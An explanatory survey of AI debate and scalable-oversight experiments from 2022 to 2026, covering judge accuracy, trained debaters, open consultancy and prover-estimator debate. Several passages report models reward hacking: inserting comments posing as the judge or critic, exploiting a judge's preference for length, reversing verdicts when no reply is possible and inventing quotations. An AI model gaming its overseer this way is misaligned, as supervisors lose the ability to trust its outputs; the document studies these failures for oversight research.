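*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled its debate experiment on the DeepMind design and compared a wider range of judges on TruthfulQA. Judges with greater general ability did better, while the debaters' performance stayed constant as their ability changed. The paper describes this as promising, since a capable judge might stay effective against very persuasive debaters. However, the debaters' constant performance partly follows from the experiment's design, as it did in the self-play debates of Khan and colleagues.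 More capable judges are also more likely to know the answers to TruthfulQA without a debate, so their higher accuracy does not by itself show that debate helped.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* came closer to the main question in May 2026. It used code and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and it let both sides choose their positions, much as the DeepMind team had suggested. A proposer wrote a solution and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. This was compared with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

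The study scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well they identify correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. The table shows how many problems each model solved alone and how many points debate added to the judge's score over open consultancy.

| Problems | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
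| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

These gains are more encouraging than the 2024 results because no model in the baseline had to defend an answer it considered wrong. In the three pairs where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while its tendency to reject correct solutions hardly changed. In the DeepMind study, better protection against wrong answers had meant rejecting more right ones. The difference may be that the 2026 critics could agree with a good solution instead of having to invent objections.

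Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge alone at making this distinction. The judges in these pairs also checked less when there was a critic. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judges that benefited from debate checked in at least 78% of cases in every format.

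*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that developers test for both conditions before relying on debate, which would address the problem seen with Gemma 7B in 2024. The proposal is based on only five pairs of models, and debate helped in the three most capable, so the data cannot separate the effect of the two conditions from that of general ability. The benefit may also depend on honest critics. In the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's case scored within three points of the critic, so they had largely adopted its verdicts, and a deceptive critic might have misled them.

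The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues also used stronger debaters instead of a hidden text, and the results with model judges were again mixed. Debate made GPT-5.2 significantly more accurate, but not Claude Sonnet 4. Two of the weakest judges, Gemma 7B in 2024 and Qwen3-4B on the code problems, did not benefit from debate when nothing was hidden. The pattern from 2024 has therefore held only partly, because debate can now produce sizeable gains without an information gap, but only with some judges.

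Researchers have since begun to train models through debates with weaker judges, which the DeepMind team had left to future work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies before a judge decides. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's ratings replace people's. Reward hacking means learning to get good ratings without doing the task well. Carro and colleagues credit Kenton's team with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF. They also describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

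## NYU's 2024 follow-ups: trained debaters and code questions

In one 2024 project, NYU researchers trained models to win debates and found a small gain in judge accuracy. Google DeepMind's debaters that year, like those of Khan and colleagues, were existing models following a prompt. In another NYU project from 2024, people who couldn't program judged questions about code, so they lacked a relevant skill and not just access to a text. The project stopped after two pilots because the models were too bad at defending wrong answers.

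In an interim write-up of the training project, Arnesen, Rein and Michael wrote that training models to win debates would let them observe directly how the models adapt and whether debate still works. They chose open models and shared their code to help researchers outside the major AI companies.

### How the training worked

The finished paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, appeared in September 2024. It used hidden-passage debates about hard QuALITY questions. Each side wrote an opening speech at the same time, read the other's, and wrote one more. The judge read all four speeches and could not ask questions.

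The debaters began as Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The team used a version that could take in up to 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) instead of 8,000, because the stories run to more than 10,000. The team first trained the model to imitate 564 speeches from NYU's human debates and 2,010 speeches by GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 selection, from the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

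A second model, GPT-4-Turbo, acted as judge and supplied the reward. The team trained it on 1,611 debates and consultancies from the same two experiments to predict the human judges' verdicts and confidence. About a tenth of those verdicts may have been wrong. Without this training, GPT-4-Turbo gave overconfident probabilities and sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants are right only half the time. The judge never trained on the new debaters' speeches, and the debaters' reward did not depend on the answer key.

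The debaters then argued against copies of themselves. In each debate, the team picked one side as the target. The target wrote two different openings while its opponent wrote one, which split the debate into two versions. In each version, the target wrote two different second speeches. The judge read the four finished debates and gave a probability for the target's answer in each. A second speech's score was the probability from its debate, and an opening's score was the average probability from the two debates that contained it. For example, if the judge gave 70% and 50% after one opening and 40% and 20% after the other, the openings scored 60% and 30%.

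This gave three pairs of speeches to compare: the two openings and the two second speeches in each version. With 1,252 questions and each side taking a turn as the target, the team collected 7,512 pairs. It repeated the process with the improved model, then went back to the imitation model and trained it on all the pairs together.

To learn from the pairs, the team adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to produce the better of two outputs. Suppose speeches y₀ and y₁ answer the same prompt x and have scores r₀ and r₁. The target probability that y₀ is the better speech is

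P = σ(γ·r₀ − γ·r₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability implied by the model is

P_θ = σ(β·[log(π_θ(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x))]).

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training would write a speech, and π_ref is the same probability for the imitation model it started from. P_θ therefore rises when training has made y₀ more likely relative to y₁. The constant β controls how far the model must move from its starting point to match the target. Training minimises

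L = H(P, P_θ) + α·L_imitation(y_w).

H is the cross-entropy, −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ), which is smallest when P_θ equals P. The last term, with a weight α of 0.005, trains the model to imitate y_w, the higher-scoring speech. The paper prints this term as α·π_θ(y_w), but minimising that would make y_w less likely, the opposite of the term's stated purpose.

Standard DPO records only which speech was better. With γ set to 7, the value used for debate, scores of 80% and 60% give a target of about 80%, while scores of 51% and 50% give about 52%. A large difference in the judge's confidence therefore affects training much more than a tiny one. In a trial with one round of training, models trained with this version beat those that used the logarithm or the log-odds of the judge's confidence, and both of those beat standard DPO.

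### What training changed

Training made the debaters more persuasive. The final model won 82.5% of its debates against the imitation model. When two copies of the same model debated each other, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the final model than with the imitation model (p < 10⁻⁶). Anthropic's 2023 reinforcement learning experiments had found no strong effect of this kind.

The p-value is surprisingly small for a test set of 433 questions. The four-point gain corresponds to about 17 questions. Even if training had corrected 17 wrong verdicts and spoiled none, a test with one verdict per question would give p ≈ 0.00002, so the calculation must include several judgments per question. The p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gain on these questions, but it is much weaker evidence that training would help with other questions or another judge.

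The team also trained consultants to persuade the same judge. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before this training and about 50% afterwards, but its accuracy showed no clear trend. If accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, the consultants' success rate would have risen from 54% to 68% when they defended a right answer and from 18% to 32% when they defended a wrong one, a gain of 14 points in each case. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, very persuasive consultants limited the judge's accuracy. That limit does not apply here, because the judge accepted only about half of the consultants' answers even after training.

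The team used these consultants in two further comparisons to find out why debate did better. In ensembled consultancy, one consultant argued for each answer, and the team averaged two separate judgments. In double consultancy, the judge read both cases together, but neither consultant had seen the other's case.

| What the judge read | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
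| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage over a single consultant thus came from the judge hearing and comparing a case for each answer. Replying to an opponent can explain at most the last two points, and some of that may come from the debaters' different training. This fits the finding that judges were equally accurate in one-turn and two-turn debates. The paper concludes that either the judge gained nothing from the rebuttals or the rebuttals were too poor to help.

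The arguments do suggest that having an opponent helped during training. The final debaters used 96% more quoted words than the imitation model. Trained consultants used 70% fewer, though barely significantly so, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in the first. An untrained GPT-4o ranked the debaters almost exactly as the trained judge did (correlation 0.98), but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51). Apparently the debaters had learned to argue in ways that worked on both judges, while the consultants had learned what persuaded one in particular. More quotation may explain much of the gain in judge accuracy, as it may have in the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

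The debaters were still weak. In a sample debate between two copies of the final model, one got stuck in its second speech and repeated "It's not big, but" dozens of times. When the team let the imitation model choose which answer to defend, it chose correctly on only 66% of the questions, even though it had the story. Debate still helped the judge on the questions the model got wrong, where the judge was right 65.7% of the time after debate and 56.7% after a single consultancy. But the experiment tested an information gap with the capability gap reversed, because the debaters had the story but were much less capable than the judge, GPT-4-Turbo.

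### The plan from 2023

In their 2023 paper, Michael and colleagues had called for training debaters with varied questions, a judge trained on human judgments, and exploration by dishonest debaters. The dishonest human debaters might have given up too easily, so the researchers wanted training to find any dishonest strategy that could reliably defeat honest debaters. They also wanted a well-calibrated judge that would remain uncertain when the arguments became too complicated, instead of confidently choosing the wrong answer.

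The 2024 judge learned from human judgments, which improved its calibration, but the questions all came from the same reading test. The debater also explored only modestly, because it learned only by comparing pairs of its own speeches. Training could lead it to use a deceptive tactic more often if it already tried that tactic occasionally, but could not reward a tactic that never appeared in its speeches. The method also penalised large departures from the imitation model. The 4-point gain is therefore evidence that debate withstands mild pressure to win, and the paper leaves open whether stronger models would find ways to confuse the judge.

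### Code questions for people who can't program

The other NYU project, whose members included Bowman, Michael and Khan, tried to create a large skill gap between debaters and judges. The judges were people with no programming experience. They saw a short function and an input, and had to choose between the real output and a plausible wrong one written by GPT-4. Models argued in debates and consultancies, and the judges could also search the web. In DeepMind's coding task, the judges also saw everything the debaters saw, but they were models that could program.

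Quoting works less well with code than with a story, because the reader has to know the rules of the programming language to understand the quotation. Suppose a Python function contains the line "return word[1:3]", and the input is "planet". The dishonest debater quotes the line and says that it returns letters one to three, "pla". The honest debater quotes the same line and says that it returns "la", because Python counts positions from zero and stops before the second number. Both quotations are exact, and to someone who has never programmed, the wrong reading looks more natural. When NYU's human debaters quoted a story in which someone complained that "a fat little Russian" had framed two Cubans, any reader could understand the complaint.

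The judge in this example could look up the rule. In a longer function, the judge would also have to track how each line changes the values passed to the next, and a false claim about any step could lead to the wrong output. Judges seldom used the search tool for such checks, visiting an average of 0.95 websites in the first pilot and 0.7 in the second. One reader of the results suggested that judges should have asked both models what to search for.

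Each pilot had five judges, all with experience from the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Every judge had the same four questions, two as debates and two as consultancies. The first pilot used GPT-4-Turbo and questions from HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems. Judges who heard a lone consultant were right so often that the team doubted the test was valid. Testing whether people can detect lies requires lies that sometimes work, and the models could not argue competently for the wrong output on easy questions.

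For the second pilot, the team switched to harder problems from the APPS set and to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Claude refused to help when its prompt hinted at lying, so the team removed all instructions to mislead the judge. The team also gave the models a record of the function's intermediate values to make their arguments more concrete. For the dishonest side, another copy of Claude altered this record to fit the wrong output. Adding the records had little effect. On the harder questions, even the models defending the right output made too many mistakes, and the team dropped the project in that form.

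Each condition had ten sessions per pilot, far too few to compare debate with consultancy. A judge who is right eight times out of ten could have a true accuracy from about 44% to 97%. With only four questions, one unusually easy question could also change the result considerably.

The high accuracy under consultancy showed that dishonest models were failing to deceive people, but not whether they were unable to lie convincingly or unwilling to because their developers had trained them to be honest. Claude's refusals are evidence of unwillingness, while the errors by models defending the right output are evidence of limited ability. Because the team changed the model, the questions and the prompts together, it could not tell how much each contributed. In the pilots, honest and dishonest models had the same prompts. The team had earlier tried giving them different prompts, but the two sides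 always differed noticeably in style or formatting, which could have given the dishonest one away.

The team did not see the result as evidence against debate, which seems right because consultancy never became the hard test it was supposed to be. They thought the experiment might work with models that have no training in honesty, which AI companies may have internally, or with Llama 3 70B, a larger open model, if it were trained for the purpose. In 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* avoided the need for skilled liars by letting both sides argue for what they believed about a piece of code. But its judges were models, so it did not test whether debate can help people who can't read code.

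### Debates as training material for a weak supervisor

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) instead applied debate to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model labels examples and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers hope that the stronger model will be more accurate than the weaker one, because it already has much of the knowledge the labels are meant to teach.

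In this study, two copies of the open model Qwen-14B, neither trained to debate, debated for three turns whether a proposed answer was correct. The team attached the transcripts to the examples used to train the smaller Qwen-7B on correct labels. Four of these smaller models, each with different debates, then labelled new examples, and the team trained Qwen-14B on the average of their labels.

| Test | Small model alone | Large model, ordinary weak labels | Large model, labels made with debate | Large model, correct labels |
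|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| AnthropicHH (preferred chatbot replies) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

The study reports how much of the gap between the first and last columns each method closes:

performance gap recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model).

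On SciQ, debate recovered 2.6 of 3.4 points, or 76%, compared with 44% for ordinary labels. These percentages make small differences look large, since debate improved on ordinary labels by only 0.6 to 1.1 points. The 70% recovered on AnthropicHH means very little, because every model scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The comparison in the table also combines two changes, because the debate method not only added debates but also averaged four supervisors, while the ordinary method used one. Lang and colleagues found that four supervisors with different debates did better than four that shared the same debates, so at least some of the gain came from the variety of debates.

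Lang and colleagues' own example also makes it doubtful that refutation contributed much. The question was what people use to lift scrap iron, and the proposed answer was electromagnets. The dishonest debater claimed that an electromagnet's field is too weak to lift heavy loads. The honest debater just repeated that electromagnets lift magnetic materials and called the opposing argument flawed, but Lang and colleagues present this reply as a convincing refutation.

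### Training against a weaker judge in 2026

NYU's 2024 paper measured whether training the debaters made the judge more accurate. A developer cares more about whether the training makes the model's own answers more accurate, because in the 2018 proposal the trained system answers without a debate. Google DeepMind measured this in August 2026 in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

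The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy of the model wrote a solution, and another copy with the same weights criticised it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. For example, if six votes favoured the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The judge did not change during training, and the team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

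Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between that and the no-critic peak. The gain at the peak is small, and the stability probably matters more, because a developer without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

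The model without a critic learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team reported that a single model trained on a judge's ratings had learned to exploit the judge in every setup the team tried.

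The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. The team prevented this by penalising criticisms above a limit set between 50 and 150 words, although such a limit may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with the limit, the critic stopped acknowledging when solutions were correct. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for attacking them.

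Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, but their critic was harder to control. It learned to call a solution correct at first and then wrong in the final speech, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The accuracy of the solutions rose anyway, probably because the judge was still more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one. The DeepMind paper suggests that the two results differ partly because the model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of the problems before training. Their critic also had the last word, which made its late reversals possible.

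DeepMind also tested rebuttals. With the normal judge, letting the first model reply to the critic brought no advantage, as in NYU's 2024 experiment. The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Debate with a reply kept this weaker judge accurate for longer than debate without one, and the trained model's accuracy nearly matched the result with the normal judge. But the behaviour behind this was not encouraging, as the critic invented quotations and the first model answered with accusations in capital letters.

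In another test, the team used correct answers to train the critic. It became accurate when trained to decide for itself whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when trained to convince the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from it. Judges in DeepMind's 2024 logic debates also often ignored correct criticism.

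## Which comparisons between the studies hold

Judges reached 84% accuracy in NYU's 2023 experiment with human debaters. In the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, where models debated, human judges reached 88% and the model judge 76%. These figures do not show that GPT-4-Turbo debated better than NYU's competitive debaters, and the conclusion that people judge better than models needs qualifying. The table covers the main experiments from 2022 to 2024. It leaves out NYU's two code pilots, which were too small to give usable accuracy figures.

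| Study | Debaters | Judges | Gap | Rounds | Evidence for the judge | Judge asks questions | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU, single-turn, 2022 | People | People | Information, narrowed by access to the story | 1 | Whole story for 90 seconds, plus snippets | No | Story alone; story and snippets |
| NYU, two-turn, 2022 | People | People | Information, narrowed by access to the story | 2 | Whole story for five minutes per judgment, plus snippets | No | Story and snippets |
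| NYU, live debates, 2023 | People | People | Information | Judge decides (average 2.7) | Verified quotes | Yes | Consultancy |
| NYU, GPT-4 debates, 2023 | GPT-4 | People | Information | Judge decides (average 3.8) | Verified quotes | Yes | Consultancy |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Claude 2, trained | Model, trained | Information | 1 | Quotes labelled verified or unverified | No | Naive judge |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Four models, with selected arguments | People and models | Information | 3 | Quotes labelled verified or unverified | In one version | Consultancy, naive judge, expert judge |
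| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Same model or weaker ones | Information, capability, both or neither | 3 | Quotes, or the whole problem | Only in consultancy | Consultancy, direct question answering, expert judge |
| NYU, trained debaters, 2024 | Small Llama 3 model, trained | GPT-4-Turbo, trained | Information, with debaters less capable than the judge | 2 | Quotes | No | Consultancy with one or two consultants |

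Nearly every pair of rows differs in several columns. NYU's 84% came from debates between people that ran as long as the judge wanted, while the 88% in Khan and colleagues' later study came from three-round debates between models. NYU dropped questions that readers could answer from a sentence or two of context, whereas Khan and colleagues kept those that readers had rated unambiguous. NYU's judges were also its debaters, while the later study hired 30 people as judges and kept 21. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain the four-point gap. With 154 debates at NYU and roughly 240 judgments per format in the later study, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points.

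Even QuALITY is not quite the same test across the studies, because Kenton and colleagues used random wrong answers instead of the most tempting ones. The order of the answers seems to matter less. Kenton and colleagues tried presenting each question in both orders, much as Khan and colleagues had, and found no significant change in average accuracy, so they consider randomising the position of the right answer enough.

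### Comparisons that change one thing

NYU's 2023 experiment comes closest to changing only the debater, because people and GPT-4 argued under the same rules before judges from the same pool. Judge accuracy was six points lower in debate and six points higher in consultancy with GPT-4 than with human debaters. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control the conditions perfectly. They added GPT-4 only in July, five months after the first debates, and some participants had changed by then. The six-point difference in debate is also not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.22).

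The conditions differ more on a second measure in their paper. It divides the probability a judge assigned to the right answer at the end by the probability assigned at the start, and takes the base-2 logarithm. A judge who goes from 50% to certainty gains one bit. Judges gained 0.09 bits per round in debates between people and 0.01 or less in the other three conditions. For GPT-4 debates the figure rounds to zero, although judges were right 78% of the time, because hesitant correct judgments raise it only slightly and confident mistakes lower it a lot. A supervisor who only needs a verdict would care more about accuracy, while one who acts on the judge's stated confidence would care more about the bits, and by that measure only the human debates helped much.

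The best evidence on the effect of changing the judge is the 12-point gap between people and GPT-4-Turbo in the study by Khan and colleagues. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the debates for both kinds of judge under the same rules, but the software generated a new transcript for every human judgment, so the two figures may not rest on identical debates. The people had also practised for weeks, and the model had not. Most importantly, people were also 12 points ahead when they saw only the question and the answers, though on a different and very small set of questions. If that lead is real, people gained no more from the debates than the model did.

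People do not always judge more accurately than language models. In the 2025 study by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o judged claims about COVID-19 as accurately as people did, though it may have relied partly on information from its training.

The least confounded comparison is between model judges. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same tournament debates, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate for every debater. Its lead may be slightly inflated because it had also chosen the drafts used in the debates, so the other two judges were reading arguments selected to persuade a different model.

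Consultancy doesn't allow such a clean comparison when the judge asks the questions. A better judge asks better questions and gets a different transcript, so the final accuracy reflects skill at both questioning and judging.

Persuasiveness ratings also depend on the judge. In the DeepMind study, Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than expected from its general ability. Kenton and colleagues speculate that models prefer text from their own family. Such a preference would distort a tournament between different models, but not self-play, where the same model argues both sides.

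### How much of the gap did debate close?

One way to allow for different starting points is performance gap recovered, the ratio that Lang and colleagues used for models trained on weak labels. Applied to judges, it is

performance gap recovered = (accuracy with the method − naive accuracy) / (expert accuracy − naive accuracy).

The last two columns of the table are calculated from published accuracies. A value of 0 means that the judge did no better than a naive judge could by guessing, and 1 means that the judge did as well as someone with the full text. For NYU's human debates, the value is (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50) = 34 / 42.5 = 0.80.

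| Debaters and judge | Naive | Expert | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU, people judging people | 50% | 92.5% | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| NYU, people judging GPT-4 | 50% | 92.5% | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4-Turbo judging itself, 2024 | 48% | 92.5% | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo, 2024, low ceiling | 60% | 89% | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo, 2024, high ceiling | 60% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.45 |

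The two 92.5% figures match by coincidence. One is NYU's estimate, and the other is GPT-4-Turbo's measured accuracy with the whole story. NYU did not test naive judges, so its 50% figure for them is the accuracy of a coin flip, which is consistent with the probabilities judges gave before reading any arguments.

The last two rows show how much the ratio depends on the ceiling. Khan and colleagues treated their 89% ceiling as a lower bound, so the true ceiling could be anywhere from 89% to 100%. Naive judges scored 60%, so the gap is only 29 to 40 points, and raising the ceiling from 89% to 90% lowers the ratio by about 0.03. Debate's 88% accuracy could therefore mean that it closed nearly all of the gap or only 70% of it.

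If both studies had a ceiling of 100%, debate would have recovered nearly equal shares of the gap, 0.68 with the people in the NYU study and 0.70 with those in the later study. If the ceiling were 89% in both, the same debates would give 0.87 and 0.97.

Comparing two methods within a study avoids the problem, because the ceiling cancels out of the ratio between them. At NYU, debate recovered 1.4 times as much as consultancy (34/24). In the 2024 study, it recovered 1.6 times as much with human judges (28/18) and 4.6 times as much with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge (27.6/6). The ratio still depends on the floor. If the human judges of 2024 had started from 50% instead of 60%, their ratio would also have been about 1.4.

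On tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge, there is no text that could make a naive judge an expert. The debater's accuracy could serve as the ceiling, but when the judge and debaters are the same model, the ceiling equals the floor and the formula divides by zero. This is one reason direct question answering is the more useful comparison on such tasks.

### The dispute over consultancy

The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time by design, so even within one study, debate might look good mainly because consultancy is so bad.

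NYU's results show how much depends on the even split. Judges were right about 88% of the time when a human consultant defended the right answer and 60% when one defended the wrong answer. If consultants defended the right answer on a share a of the questions and judges behaved no differently, accuracy would be

0.60 + 0.28a.

Judges' calculated accuracy with consultants is 74% when consultants are right half the time, and it reaches debate's 84% when they are right about 86% of the time. If consultants were right 90% of the time, a judge who believed them without checking anything would score 90%, higher than judges scored with debate.

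Defenders of the baseline see starting both methods at 50% as an advantage, because any accuracy above that comes from the method and differences between methods are easier to detect. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on people's ratings. Michael later argued in an online discussion that a supervisor who defers to a model known to be 90% accurate isn't supervising it. He added that nobody was proposing to use the worst-case consultant in practice.

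That discussion was about a post by Roger (2024), *Open consultancy*, which argues for letting the consultant choose its answer. A model trained to be as convincing as possible will pick the right answer whenever the best case for it is more convincing than the best case for the wrong answer, even if the model would otherwise deceive the supervisor. After training, the supervisor can take the model's choice as the final answer without consulting the judge.

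Roger also describes a case in which open consultancy would beat debate. Let c_c and c_i vary at random around ε and −ε, with a standard deviation σ much larger than ε. A judge who compares the two arguments is then right only slightly more than half the time (about 56% if ε is a tenth of σ). An open consultant cannot predict the random part, so it always chooses the side that is more convincing on average, which is the correct one. The example assumes that each argument is equally convincing whether the judge hears it alone or with the other. Roger calls his assumptions somewhat unrealistic, and this one rules out the main benefit debate is supposed to have.

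Khan objected on this point in the same discussion. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert who saw only one of them might accept either, but a judge in a debate would see both and have to choose. If a judge who hears only one side is sometimes easier to convince of the wrong answer, open consultancy trains the model to argue for that answer.

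Michael thought open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate, in which a trained model picks the answer it predicts will win and defends it against the next most likely one. Roger agreed that debate used for training would have the same advantage. He also accepted ordinary consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work, but not for those asking how best to use an untrusted expert.

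He estimated a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY. DeepMind's test of open consultancy did not settle this, because the team trained no consultants and counted the judge's verdict, not the consultant's choice, as the answer. In a discussion of the paper by Kenton and colleagues, Roger asked for an experiment that would train a consultant to convince the judge and see whether it learned to defend answers it believed to be wrong.

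DeepMind's 2026 training experiment is a fairly close comparison, since the model that trained without a critic eventually became less accurate as it learned to fool the judge. That result favours Khan's side of the argument, although the model was solving mathematical problems rather than choosing between two given answers.

Other baselines are stricter tests of debate. Kenton and colleagues would count it as strong evidence if debate clearly beat direct question answering, and as stronger evidence if it matched a judge who had read the text. NYU's 2024 project gave the judge a separate consultant for each answer, which cut debate's lead from nine points to two. This baseline is probably the most informative about refutation, since the judge hears both sides in either setup but the two sides can answer each other only in debate.

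### Hidden texts and hidden flaws

A win over all of these baselines on QuALITY would still not show that debate can make up for a gap in reasoning ability between the judge and the debaters. A judge can check a verified quote with almost no effort, and this gets no harder as the debaters get cleverer. When the dispute is about reasoning, the judge has to check a step in an argument, and a clever debater can choose steps that are hard to check. In OpenAI's physics debates, some arguments contained a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater could locate.

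Few such arguments appeared in the NYU debates. The closest category in the error analysis, debates that even attentive judges would find hard to follow, applied to 4% of the wrong judgments in human debates, or one debate. But short quotes could often settle the questions, as they did in the debates about the asteroid and the Russian spy, and a dishonest debater has little chance to hide a flaw when the opponent can point to a sentence that contradicts the whole case.

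The format also made obfuscated arguments less likely to be a problem. In the 2018 proposal, debaters narrow their dispute until the judge has to check only one small claim, and obfuscated arguments depend on this narrowing. Khan and colleagues point out that their judges weighed the whole transcript instead. NYU's judges did the same. Michael and colleagues also departed from the proposal by not telling judges to punish exposed lies as heavily as possible, since an honest debater may misread a story. These experiments therefore provide evidence about judging whole debates, but very little about the step-by-step version that the theory covers.

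### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a way to fix the step-by-step version. In the older form, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and Bob has to pick out a false one, which he can't do if he knows only that one of them is false. In the new form, Bob instead estimates the probability that each subclaim is true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong.

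1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for the answer, and Alice gets a small initial reward that depends on how well the two agree.
2. Alice declares Bob's probability too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. Alice earns a reward if they show that she was right about his earlier estimate.
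4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat. At the last level, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

With k levels left to go, Alice's reward is

r^k · a · (m − p),

and Bob loses the same amount. Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and a is −1 if Alice called it too high, 1 if too low and 0 if about right. To get m, the protocol draws answers to the subclaims at random from Bob's new probabilities and sets m to 1 if they support the claim and 0 if they don't. Because r is less than 1 and k counts down, later rounds are worth more.

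For example, suppose Bob gave a claim a 90% probability, and the claim holds only if two independent subclaims are both true. If he now gives each subclaim 60%, the implied probability of the claim is 36%. If Alice had called the 90% too high, her expected reward would be 0.54 times r^k.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a huge number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten intervals and asserts that none contains the smallest factor. Bob can quickly test that the number is not prime, but he cannot find the factor. He gives each interval a 10% chance of containing it, which is consistent with his belief that Alice's overall claim is false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick an empty interval, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that interval the same way, the error shrinks to about one point, so she cannot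 benefit from hiding the flaw.

The proof shows that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a minimum average payoff whatever Bob does. It also shows that for every dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff below a limit that depends on how often her answers are correct, using only moderately more computation than she does. If training lets Bob adapt to whatever strategy Alice settles on, and the assumptions below hold, Alice does best by answering correctly almost every time.

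The most restrictive assumption is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with q steps that must all hold is less stable, with ρ equal to q. The protocol takes clearly less work than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than q, so it suits a body of evidence better than a long chain of deductions.

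Alice must also know the answers to her own subclaims, and human judgments at the last level must be correct. If Alice cannot find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is right, so some true answers would earn no reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the side of safety.

Each step can have only a few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two and more than a billion for ten. The payoff guaranteed to an honest Alice also shrinks quickly with depth, as 1/ρ^(d+1) for d levels. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, it is 1/4,096, on a scale where the last round alone can be worth up to 1. So small an advantage might be hard to detect in training, though Alice's payoff in practice may be higher than the guaranteed minimum.

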